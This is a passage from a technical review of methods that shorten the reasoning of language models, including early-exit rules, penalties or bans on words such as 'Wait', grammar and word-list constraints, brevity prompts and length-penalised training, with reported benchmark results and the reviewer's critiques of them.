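Confidence did better in both places, so DEER's advantage doesn't come only from checking at transitions. But these problems are all competition mathematics with short answers. On a set of programming tasks in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, DEER lowered one 8-billion-parameter model's score by 7.6 points. On problems with images, it lowered one model's score by 14.5 points while saving only 11.5 per cent of the tokens.

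### Repeated steps

The argument for short chains objects to redundant text, and neither agreement nor confidence measures redundancy. PUMA, the method proposed in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, does. A small model turns each step $r_t$ into a list of numbers, $f(r_t)$. The researchers trained it so that a step which restates earlier work gets numbers similar to those of the original, while a step that makes progress does not. By default, PUMA compares each step with the one before it:

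$$s_t = \cos\big(f(r_{t-1}), f(r_t)\big)$$

A score near 1 means the steps are similar in content. If the score is above 0.35, PUMA prompts for a trial answer, and does so again at the next repetitive step. It stops the chain if the first answer has a confidence above 0.98, the second answer is the same, and confidence has not fallen by more than 0.03. A fallback rule can end a repetitive chain of more than 50 steps if a trial answer has reached a confidence of 0.8.

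REFRAIN also looks for repetition. As *CALM* describes it, the method identifies steps that both reflect on earlier work and repeat it.

PUMA saved an average of 26.2 per cent of tokens across five models and five benchmarks in mathematics and science. For the three models with detailed results, average accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.2 points, which the researchers attribute partly to avoiding late changes to the answer. This is doubtful because all three models improved on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 questions, but got slightly worse on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, which have hundreds. The average gives each benchmark equal weight despite these differences in size. In *CALM*'s rerun with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on a slightly different set of benchmarks, PUMA lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

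Removing parts of PUMA shows what each contributes. These are averages for the same 7-billion-weight model:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 58.0% | 0% |
| PUMA | 60.2% | 35.6% |
| Without the redundancy test | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| Without the agreement test | 57.3% | 37.8% |
| Without the confidence test | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| Without the fallback for long chains | 59.2% | 22.6% |

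Confidence matters most, as Mo and colleagues' results suggest. Redundancy helps show when to check a chain, but it is a poor reason to stop one. In the puzzle, the model repetitively rechecks its first five solutions just before it finds the other two. The fallback rule saves many tokens with little loss of accuracy because most of the chains it ends would have reached a wrong answer.

### The cost of checking

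Every trial answer uses tokens. If a program checks every 64 tokens and each trial answer takes up to 32, checking can add up to 50% more tokens. At that maximum, a rule would have to cut a third of the chain to break even. Most trial answers are shorter than 32 tokens, and in Mo and colleagues' tests checking reduced the saving by 4 to 7 percentage points. They note that the totals in the original reports on Dynasor and DEER exclude these tokens.

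Checking adds the most tokens when repeated checks don't stop the chain. On GPQA, one model generated about four times as many tokens with DEER as in its full chains. On programming tasks, where a trial answer may be a whole program, Dynasor roughly tripled another model's token count and lowered its accuracy by 8.8 points.

Saving tokens doesn't guarantee a faster answer, because stopping a chain early can require interrupting the model many times. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* timed two models, with 7 and 14 billion weights. DEER was slower than the full chain on both, and Dynasor was faster on the smaller model but much slower on the larger. PUMA was 1.40 and 1.28 times as fast as the full chain. It checks only after a repetitive step, so its trial answers took less than 0.6 seconds per question. Its redundancy detector added about 1 per cent to the running time.

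### Fewer tokens or fewer errors

The best of these rules save about a fifth to a third of the tokens on mathematics and leave accuracy roughly unchanged. The saving is useful, but the argument for short chains is that they reduce errors. To reach the ceiling that Guan and colleagues calculated for early exit, a rule would have to distinguish a right answer that the model is about to abandon from a wrong one that it is about to correct. Rules based on agreement evidently can't do this, and rules based on confidence seem to do it just well enough to avoid losing accuracy.

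NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, is the closest these experiments come to testing hallucination. The agreement rule raised accuracy on it by 0.8 to 4 points for all five of Liu and Wang's models. In examples they read, full chains sometimes replaced a correct answer. This is modest evidence that stopping early can help with facts, but accuracy doesn't separate false answers from refusals. Early exit could even increase hallucination on questions the model can't answer, because a prompt that ends in "Final Answer:" may lead it to guess instead of saying "I don't know".

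The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, even where the questions are newer. *TERMINATOR* (2026), which trains a predictor of the best stopping point, tests some of the most recent models, including two Ministral 3 reasoning models that appear from their version number to date from December 2025. Leading models of late 2026 may have less to gain, because some of them already write shorter chains than their predecessors. Outsiders would also struggle to test these rules on closed models, since early exit requires inserting text into the chain and, for DEER and PUMA, reading the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

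## Constraints on which words a model may write

Restricting which words a model can use is milder than stopping its chain early, which discards everything the model would have written next. This kind of constraint lets the model finish its chain. It requires a list, either of words the model doesn't need or of the only words it may use, rather than a way to detect when the answer is settled.

### Penalties and bans

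Both kinds of list act on the logits before the program draws a token. Suppose a model is about to begin a sentence and only three words are likely: "Wait" with a logit of 3.0, "So" with 2.5 and "Thus" with 2.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are:

| Rule | "Wait" | "So" | "Thus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| Penalty of 3 on "Wait" | 5% | 59% | 36% |
| Ban on "Wait" | 0% | 62% | 38% |

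A penalty of $\alpha$ multiplies a word's odds by $e^{-\alpha}$, which is about one twentieth when $\alpha$ is 3. A ban sets the word's logit to minus infinity, or to a very large negative number.

A model that strongly prefers a word can still write it if the word is penalized, but not if it is banned. If the logit of "Wait" were 8, for example, a penalty of 3 would lower its probability only from 99 to 88 per cent. This matters if models give "Wait" an especially high logit when something has gone wrong.

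However, truncation can turn a penalty into a ban. In the second row, "So" and "Thus" together have just over 95 per cent of the probability. If the program then applies a top-p of 0.95, it removes "Wait".

### Leaving an approach too soon

Some chains are long because the model starts many approaches and finishes none. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this underthinking. In the paper's main example, QwQ-32B-Preview found a workable approach within 411 tokens, but then tried 24 others and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens.

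Wang and colleagues found that wrong answers from the reasoning models they tested used 225 per cent more tokens than right ones and contained 418 per cent more changes of approach. Harder problems could explain both differences, so they had two other models judge whether each abandoned approach could have led to the right answer. More than 70 per cent of the wrong answers contained at least one abandoned approach judged capable of doing so.

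But the judges were not reliable enough for this to be conclusive. When tested on approaches with known outcomes, they accepted 18 per cent of the bad ones. If such mistakes were independent, the judges would have a 70 per cent chance of accepting at least one approach in a chain of six bad ones.

The remedy is a temporary penalty on words that begin a new approach, such as "Alternatively". If $z_t(v)$ is the logit of token $v$ at position $t$, the program uses

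$$\hat z_t(v) = \begin{cases} z_t(v) - \alpha & \text{if } v \text{ is a switching token and } t < \Psi + \beta \\ z_t(v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\Psi$ is the position where the current approach began. Wang and colleagues chose $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 600$, so the penalty applies only to the first 600 tokens of each approach. *SmartSwitch* (2025) gives a reason for such a limit, arguing that changing approach is harmful only when frequent and hasty.

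| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without penalty | With penalty | Switching tokens without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH-500 problems | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

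Accuracy rose in every row, which rarely happened with the early-exit rules. Less switching between approaches may not explain the gains, because the largest gain came with the smallest reduction in switching. The penalty also needed tuning. On 60 older AIME problems, a penalty of 3 gave the lowest accuracy of the 20 settings shown (35.2 per cent) when it lasted 300 tokens and the highest (39.8 per cent) when it lasted 600.

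This penalty is meant to improve accuracy more than to shorten reasoning, but it can be combined with a preference for short chains. Choosing the shortest of eight answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave an accuracy of 74.4 per cent on AIME 2024 without the penalty and 78.0 per cent with it.

### Banning transition words throughout

NoWait is much more restrictive, permanently banning a longer list of words. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) built the list in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* by running QwQ-32B on AIME 2025 problems 32 times and collecting frequent words from the paragraphs it wrote. It includes "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm", but also "but", "however", "maybe", "check", "verify", "again", "now" and "any".

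For each model, the program then finds every token that contains one of these words and gives it a large negative logit. The researchers had to filter the matches by hand because the search also catches unrelated words, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". The same search would match "know" to "now" and "many" to "any".

The table shows accuracy before and after the ban, with the change in length in brackets:

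| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3 → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7 → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0% (−29%) | 70.0 → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3 → 62.7% (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3 → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7 → 64.4% (−14%) |

Chains became shorter on average in every case, while accuracy rose in five cases and fell in four. Some of the accuracy gains may have come from chains that would otherwise have reached the 32,768-token limit, since the researchers counted chains that reached it before finishing as wrong.

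Banning the words did not stop the models from checking their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false root and tested its solution in both original equations. Without the ban, it worked through essentially the same algebra five times. The ban therefore removes only some rechecks. This may be why it did so little damage here, even though adding "Wait" had helped models recover from noise in earlier experiments.

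Other models lost more. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which reasons about images, wrote about half as much but lost 3.4 points on average and 7.3 on the EMMA-mini benchmark. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025.

The researchers say the Qwen3 losses occurred because these smaller models learned to reason by imitating a teacher's chains and so depend on the wording of those chains, whereas Qwen3-32B learned through reinforcement learning. But Qwen3-32B is also larger. Comparing differently trained models of the same size would show whether training or size made the difference.

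### Waiting for the answer to settle

*CALM* uses the agreement rule from early exit to decide when to discourage transition words. It collects a trial answer at the end of each step, as Answer Convergence (Liu and Wang's agreement rule) does. When the trial answers agree, it makes further transition words less likely, but the model continues until it finishes on its own.

In a pilot test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave four identical trial answers in a row on 633 of 675 olympiad problems. Stopping at that point would have lowered accuracy from 56.4 to 46.0 per cent, as described earlier. Banning transition words from that point instead kept accuracy about the same as with the full chains and cut the number of remaining tokens by 19.9 per cent.

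Let $a_n$ be the trial answer after step $n$. The rule takes effect after step

$$b^* = \min\{n \ge 10 : a_n = a_{n-1} = a_{n-2} = a_{n-3}\}$$

From then on, the program adds a negative number $\delta$ to the logit of any token that would complete "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Hmm". There are two versions:

$$\delta_{\text{hard}} = -\infty, \qquad \delta_{\text{soft}} = -10\,(1-\rho^{c})$$

Here $c$ is the number of these words the model has written since step $b^*$, and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. The hard version is a ban. The soft version starts with no penalty at all and approaches a penalty of 10 as the words accumulate. With $\rho = 0.98$, the best of the values tested, the "Wait" that began with a 51 per cent chance would fare as follows:

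| Transition words since agreement | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Probability of "Wait" | 51% | 46% | 28% | 14% | 4% | 0.2% |

This fits the observation that rechecking can catch an error the first time but adds little by the tenth. The model can still reconsider a few times, even if its trial answers matched but were wrong.

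The main comparison averages five benchmarks in mathematics and science. These are the results for the 7-billion-weight model:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 64.6% | 8,254 |
| CALM, soft | 66.5% | 6,518 |
| CALM, hard | 65.7% | 6,192 |
| DEER | 64.5% | 6,653 |
| PUMA | 63.0% | 6,288 |
| TRACE | 59.7% | 4,344 |
| Dynasor | 57.4% | 5,565 |
| Answer Convergence | 36.1% | 1,432 |

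TRACE, another early-exit rule, combines agreement with confidence over several checks. Comparing CALM with Answer Convergence is most informative because both react to consecutive identical answers. Answer Convergence ends the chain at that signal, which lowered accuracy by 28 points, while CALM discourages three words and did not lower accuracy. However, Answer Convergence saved far more tokens.

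Across four DeepSeek distilled models, the hard version used 18.6 to 25.0 per cent fewer tokens and raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.48 points. The soft version raised accuracy by about 2 points on two models and lowered it slightly on the other two. On six further models, the reported reduction in tokens was 14 to 18.9 per cent.

The gains in accuracy are too small to rely on. AIME 2025 has 30 questions and counts for a fifth of the average, so one more right answer raises the average by two thirds of a point. Average accuracy also varied erratically with $\rho$. It was 67.1 per cent at 0.98, but 61.9 at 0.95 and 63.8 at 0.99. There is no obvious reason why such similar penalties should give such different results, and the differences are larger than the gain over full chains. Choosing the best value on the test questions would also overstate the soft version's accuracy.

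The choice of words has a clearer effect. On MATH-500, where the full chains scored 92.3 per cent, the hard version gave these results:

| Words banned after agreement | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 3,847 |
| "Wait", "Alternatively", "Hmm" | 92.3% | 2,843 |
| "Wait" only | 92.2% | 3,042 |
| "But" only | 91.4% | 3,255 |
| "Therefore" only | 91.9% | 4,000 |
| All of these and "So", "However", "Maybe" | 90.1% | 3,316 |

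Banning "Wait" accounts for most of the reduction in chain length. Banning eight words gave longer chains and more wrong answers than banning three, so banning more words doesn't necessarily shorten the chains further. Words such as "But" and "Therefore" seem to help the argument, and NoWait's list of banned words includes "but".

It is less certain that CALM needs to wait for agreement. Varying the required number of identical answers from one to six changed average accuracy by at most 1.54 points. A requirement of one simply starts the ban after step 10, since a single answer always agrees with itself. The comparison also leaves out NoWait, so it can't show how much accuracy the waiting protects. A badly chosen setting does little damage in CALM, though it could ruin an early-exit rule.

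### Words from the source

A rule can also list the words that a model may use, which is attractive because it can block answers that don't appear in the source. If the museum leaflet in the earlier example says that the museum opened in 1962 and closed for repairs in 1987, a mask that permits only words in the leaflet prevents the model from answering 1974.

*STOC-TOT* (Bi, Hajialigol and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to questions that require several facts, such as which film the winner of a 2016 honorary Academy Award made with Chris Tucker. The model breaks such a question into a tree of smaller ones and answers each from a set of passages. It then estimates how likely each branch is to lead to the right answer. The final answer comes from the branch with the highest combined estimate.

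For the answers, the program lists the words in the question and the passages, leaving out common words such as "the". With Llama models, it gives every other word a logit of minus infinity. Bi and colleagues had no access to the logits of OpenAI's GPT models, so they asked those models in the prompt to use only the listed words. Under the definition used here, that request is not a decoding constraint.

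To measure the effect, they removed this part of the method and tested it again on 200 questions from each of two datasets. The figures are the share of answers that exactly matched the reference:

| Model | Type of restriction | HotpotQA, without → with | MuSiQue, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Instruction | 40.5 → 45.5% | 24.0 → 26.5% |
| GPT-4 | Instruction | 59.5 → 62.0% | 38.5 → 42.0% |
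| Llama 2, 13B | Mask | 31.0 → 31.0% | 11.5 → 11.5% |
| Llama 2, 70B | Mask | 40.5 → 43.0% | – |
| Llama 3, 8B | Mask | 32.0 → 33.0% | 14.0 → 14.5% |

The actual masks raised scores by 0.8 points on average, fewer than two questions in 200, while the instructions raised them by 3.4. The GPT models were generally stronger, which may explain some of the difference. The instruction may also have led them to give brief answers in the wording of the passages, which raises exact-match scores.

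A word list can't ensure that an answer is true, because it permits any combination of the listed words. In the leaflet example, the model could still say that the museum opened in 1987. If the leaflet gave no opening date, the mask could prevent the model from writing "I don't know" and lead it to give a date that belongs to something else. Such a rule would have to permit refusals explicitly.

Another way to ground an answer is to make it depend more on the reasoning chain. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*, does this by computing the logits for the answer twice, once with the chain in the input and once with the question alone:

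$$\hat z = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{question and chain}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{question}}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the candidates are "12" and "15". With the chain, their logits are 2.0 and 1.5, and without it they are 1.0 and 2.0. The adjusted logits are 3.0 and 1.0, so the probability of "12" rises from 62 to 88 per cent because the chain raised its logit and lowered that of "15".

The adjustment raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K only from 89.2 to 89.9 per cent. Yamaguchi then labelled the reasoning chains by hand. When the chain was right, the adjustment corrected 10 of 33 wrong answers and spoiled no correct ones, but it corrected none of the 110 wrong answers that followed a wrong chain.

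When Yamaguchi replaced each chain with one from an unrelated question, ordinary decoding still reached 43.4 per cent, but the adjusted version fell to 27.8 per cent. An irrelevant chain does more harm when the answer follows it more closely, so this method depends on clean chains, which it can't produce itself.

### Constraints on form

Programs often need answers in a strict format, such as a formula that a calculator can read. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid, and a mask blocks every token that cannot lead to a valid string. This guarantees the form of the answer, but it can prevent the model from writing a reasoning chain.

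Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, prove that this can limit what a model is able to solve. Consider whether a list of one-way flights connects two cities, with only "yes" and "no" permitted as answers. The proof then runs as follows:

1. A finite set of permitted answers has a longest member, so the model writes at most a fixed number of tokens, however long the list of flights is.
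2. A model has a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about its numerical precision, a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce the computation behind one token.
3. A fixed number of tokens therefore also needs only a circuit of fixed depth. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰.
4. The flight problem is among the hardest in a larger class called NL. No model restricted in this way can solve it for every list unless the two classes are the same, which most specialists doubt.

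If the format lets the model reason before answering, the limit disappears. For any computer program, there is a model of fixed depth that can carry it out by writing about one token per step of the program. This does not show that a trained model will do so.

The theorem covers only grammars with finitely many valid answers. It doesn't apply to a ban on "Wait", because the model can still write a chain of any length. A model that chose to answer immediately would face the same limit, so the mask itself isn't the cause.

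The experiments support that reading. Banerjee and colleagues had nine models turn word problems into formulas. When the models wrote no reasoning chain, the grammar raised their average accuracy only slightly. Seven of the nine did worse with the grammar alone than when they first wrote an unconstrained reasoning chain, and the other two scored the same either way.

CRANE, their remedy, lets the model reason freely until it writes a pair of opening angle brackets. The grammar then applies until the closing brackets, after which the model is free again. These are results for four of the nine models:

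| Model | Grammar only | Free chain | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 38% | 43% | 46% |

Across all nine models, CRANE scored an average of 8.3 points higher than the grammar alone and 5.1 points higher than an unconstrained chain. But the test capped outputs at 600 new tokens, while QwQ-32B writes thousands on hard problems. The results therefore provide little evidence about the long chains at issue in the argument for brevity.

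CRANE still constrains parts of the chain, because some of the brackets come in the middle of the reasoning. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) leave the whole chain free and apply the format only at the end. Once the model produces a trigger token, their method, In-Writing, masks every token that doesn't fit the required format.

In the first version, an opening curly bracket could also trigger the switch from reasoning to answer. Mathematical reasoning often contains such brackets, and the program would then cut the reasoning off and force an answer. On GSM8K, this lowered accuracy by more than 30 per cent compared with the final version, in which the only trigger is the token the model produces to end its output, so the reasoning is not interrupted.

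The next table compares free output, a format imposed from the start (which included a field for reasoning), and In-Writing.

| Model and task | Free output | Format from the start | In-Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 66.2% | 48.9% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, last letters of words | 41.9% | 28.0% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, shuffled objects | 1.0% | 15.7% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 82.7% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
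| Gemma 2 9B, last letters of words | 9.3% | 39.0% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, shuffled objects | 10.0% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

An early format harmed Llama much more than Gemma. In-Writing's gains over free output come from stating the answer in a form that the scoring program can read. Better reasoning doesn't explain them, because In-Writing leaves the chain unchanged and adds 5 to 20 tokens.

A format constraint can turn a faulty chain into a valid answer without correcting the fault. In one In-Writing example, five dancers swap partners, and the question asks who is dancing with Bob at the end. Llama wrote that Bob was dancing with Helga but didn't give the letter of that option, and In-Writing added "A", which is right. But the chain had wrongly paired Bob with Lola instead of Sam after the second swap, and a later step happened to give him the right partner again.

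Nguyen and colleagues also report gains of up to 32 per cent over CRANE, but part of the gap may come from differences in scoring. They checked their own answers by hand because they found mistakes in the reference formulas, but took CRANE's scores from the original CRANE paper, which used an automatic check.

### Whether any of these rules reduce hallucination

NoWait and CALM aim for brevity, STOC-ToT for grounding, and CRANE and In-Writing for correct format. None of these papers counts hallucinations. STOC-ToT comes closest because it uses factual questions and presents its word list as a way to reduce hallucination, but it measures only how well answers match the reference.

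Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, target hallucination directly. At each position, their program scores every candidate token by combining two quantities. One is the cosine similarity between the model's internal state for that token and the average state for the tokens accepted so far. The other is the token's ordinary probability $P$:

$$F = 0.6\,\cos(h, \bar h) + 0.4\,P$$

The program rejects tokens that score below 0.4. It then scores longer segments in a similar way, rewrites weak ones and discards the worst. If the assembled answer still scores badly, the program can reply that it cannot answer.

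With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, rose from 32 to 68 per cent. Over seven datasets, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 28.3 to 51.0, compared with 34.7 for the best competing decoding method. These large gains are better evidence about factual answers than any result for NoWait or CALM.

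The score measures consistency rather than truth, though, so a false statement could score well if it fits what the model has already written, as most false statements in a snowballing chain do. A token with a similarity of 0.67 or more passes the first test even if its probability is close to zero.

Like the accuracy figures for early exit, exact match also can't separate invented facts from refusals, since neither earns any credit.

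## Prompting and training models to reason briefly

Decoding constraints shorten a model's reasoning chains without changing its tendency to write long ones. A prompt or further training can change that tendency, so even if short chains are better, decoding constraints may not be the best way to produce them.

### Asking for a short chain

*The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving* (2024) describes an early brevity prompt, which combined an instruction to think step by step and be concise with sample problems that had short solutions. In *Concise Thoughts*, Nayab, Rossolini and colleagues (2024) added a word limit to the prompt. When asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, a model wrote 67 words without a limit and 34 with a limit of 45, and answered correctly both times.

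They tested Llama2-70b, which is not a reasoning model, on GSM8K:

| Word limit in the prompt | None | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 36.0% | 31.8% | 37.1% | 38.6% | 39.8% | 41.8% |
| Right answers of at most 40 words | 0.8% | 12.7% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 8.5% | 4.5% |
| Seconds per answer | 30.1 | 17.7 | 19.8 | 21.4 | 21.6 | 23.9 |

Only the 15-word limit lowered accuracy. But accuracy rose with each looser limit, which suggests that a mild request for brevity works better than asking for the shortest possible chain. Falcon-40b, the other large model tested, lost 3 to 4 points on these problems at every limit.

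The second row shows that the model followed the instruction only loosely, as three fifths of its correct answers ran past 40 words despite a limit of 15. Models that do comply may become less accurate. In *From Long to Short* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B adjusted its length to a limit on the number of steps, but tended to prioritize meeting the limit over answering correctly.

*Chain of Draft* (2025) uses a prompt that limits each step to five words but doesn't limit the whole chain, so a harder question can still have more steps. A draft for the wire problem might read "4 × 12 = 48; 48 ÷ 6 = 8". The paper reports accuracy at least as high as with ordinary chains on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic tasks. *Chain of Draft for Software Engineering* (2025) reports that the method saves up to 92.4 per cent of tokens, but describes applying it to programming tasks as a challenge.

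Reasoning models save much less when a prompt asks for brevity, at least on hard questions. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ConciseHint*, compared two prompts with a method that inserts the words "make answer concise!" into the chain while the model is writing. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with average tokens in brackets:

| Method | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 94.8% (2,381) | 64.3% (11,634) | 53.1% (7,463) |
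| "Be concise" | 94.6% (1,597) | 64.3% (10,929) | 54.0% (6,201) |
| Prompt to match length to difficulty | 94.6% (1,263) | 63.7% (10,755) | 52.3% (5,236) |
| Hints during the chain | 94.7% (1,213) | 66.7% (10,523) | 48.1% (4,319) |
| Hints and the second prompt | 94.8% (839) | 67.0% (9,255) | 51.6% (3,150) |

The instruction "Be concise" removed a third of the tokens on school arithmetic but only 6 per cent on AIME. Hints removed more tokens on all three benchmarks. They lowered this model's GPQA score by 5 points, but raised the larger Qwen3-8B's score by a point.

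The hints become rarer as the chain grows. After $l$ tokens, the next hint comes $128 + 0.2\,l$ tokens later, so the gap is 328 tokens at 1,000 and 2,128 at 10,000. This spacing assumes that questions with long chains are hard. The method is closer to prompting than to a decoding constraint, because it adds to the model's input and doesn't forbid any output.

### Rewarding short answers

The simplest way to train a model to be brief is to train it on its own short answers. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports 30 per cent fewer tokens across five model families on GSM8K and MATH, with average accuracy unchanged.

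Reinforcement learning puts length into the reward. In a basic version, an answer earns

$$r = c - \lambda L$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $L$ is its length in thousands of tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the price of length. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

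Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Suppose a model gives two correct answers, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 3,000, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The rewards are 0.9 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the scores are +1 and −1. A wrong answer paired with a correct one would also score −1. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.001 leaves the two correct answers' scores unchanged, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap between their rewards.

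Now suppose the extra 2,000 tokens are a check that raises the chance of a right answer from 90 to 98 per cent. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the average reward is 0.80 without the check and 0.68 with it. Skipping the check therefore gives a higher reward, even though it lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points. At this value of $\lambda$, the extra 2,000 tokens increase the average reward only if they raise accuracy by more than 20 points.

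Dumitru, Peteleaza and colleagues (2025), in *ConciseRL*, show how far this can go. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with an existing length penalty at several strengths:

| Strength of penalty | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Average length | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.3% | 100% | 76.3% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 49.8% | 50% | 82.5% | 64% |
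| 0.4 | 47.6% | 41% | 74.7% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 43.5% | 35% | 55.9% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 23.2% | 14% | 16.1% | 1% |

The weakest length penalty halved the length of the chains and raised accuracy. Under the strongest, the model almost stopped reasoning about arithmetic problems, and most of its answers were wrong. Dumitru and colleagues' method replaces the token count with a conciseness score from another model, and the score counts only when the answer is right. With GPT-4.1 mini scoring conciseness, average accuracy was 49.3 per cent at 34 per cent of the original length, about 6 points higher than with the length penalty at that length.

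Averages can also hide losses on individual problems. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*, looked only at problems whose chains became shorter after training. With ThinkPrune, which trains under a strict token limit, accuracy fell on 37.5 per cent of such problems from the SAT and rose on 16.7 per cent. Their own method trains for brevity only while accuracy stays close to the original model's, and otherwise trains for accuracy. It lowered accuracy on 12.5 per cent of the problems whose chains it shortened and raised it on 31.2 per cent. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since each problem had only 16 sampled answers.

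### Estimating a best length for each question

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, address both faults of the basic reward. They sample eight answers to each question and assume that the lengths of all the answers, and of the right ones alone, follow bell curves. If all answers have mean length $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and right answers have $m_c$ and $s_c$, the chance of being right is highest at

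$$l^* = m_c - (m - m_c)\,\frac{s_c^2}{s^2 - s_c^2}$$

provided that $s$ is larger than $s_c$. If all answers average 5,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and right answers average 4,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000, the best length is about 3,670 tokens. SmartThinker then penalises only right answers that are longer than this.

It also sets $\lambda$ separately for each question, as high as possible without giving any right answer a negative score. When every sampled answer is right, $\lambda$ is zero. In the two-answer example, neither answer would become less likely.

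This estimate of the best length is rough because it uses only eight answers, and if only one is right, its length is taken as the best. The estimate also relies on natural variation in length, which can make long chains look harmful when a failed first idea caused the error.

The results are good all the same. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, with average tokens in brackets:

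| Model | Full chain | Chain cut at 8,000 tokens | SmartThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.7% (9,980) | 46.7% (5,658) | 61.9% (5,169) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.1% (8,463) | 47.2% (4,127) | 74.5% (5,382) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 88.5% (13,040) | 19.6% (5,501) | 89.0% (7,747) |

The gains in accuracy are small. The largest, for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, is seven more correct answers out of 120. The reductions in reasoning length, of 36 to 48 per cent, are much clearer. With a fixed $\lambda$, the smallest model's accuracy fell to 57.5 per cent, so setting $\lambda$ separately for each question seems to matter.

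Hu and colleagues also had another model label the reasoning on 50 problems before and after training. Key reasoning rose from 6 to 16 per cent of the chain, while exploration of alternatives fell from 87 to 77 per cent. Repetition made up only about 1 per cent before training. By these labels, training mostly removed exploration of alternatives, which a rule against repeated text would not have removed.

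### Penalising what follows the right answer

During training, the right answer is known, so a reward can use the hindsight that a stopping rule lacks. Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, do this in two stages. The model first imitates selected examples, either the shortest right answer of eight or chains without the summary that usually follows them. Reinforcement learning then subtracts the share of tokens that come after the first right answer in the text:

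$$r = c - \frac{L - L_{\text{first}}}{L}$$

The full reward also depends on the answer's format. If a chain of 4,000 tokens states the right answer after 1,000, it loses 0.75. If it states a wrong answer after 1,000 tokens and corrects it after 3,500, it loses only 0.125. The penalty doesn't apply to the work that leads to a correction, but it does discourage checks of right answers, and there is no way to tell during reasoning which answers need no check. Rakotonirina and colleagues noticed that after training, models checked their answers by a second method less often, and they think this may affect accuracy.

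On seven sets of tasks, the version without summaries shortened Qwen3-8B's output by 28 per cent and lowered its average accuracy from 69.9 to 68.7 per cent. It shortened Qwen3-32B's output by 40 per cent and lowered its average accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

On both AIME sets, the trained models produced shorter chains and were more accurate than an oracle that cuts each chain at its first right answer and lets the model finish from there. Training can also shorten the reasoning that leads to that answer, which the oracle leaves intact.

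### Removing sentences from training examples

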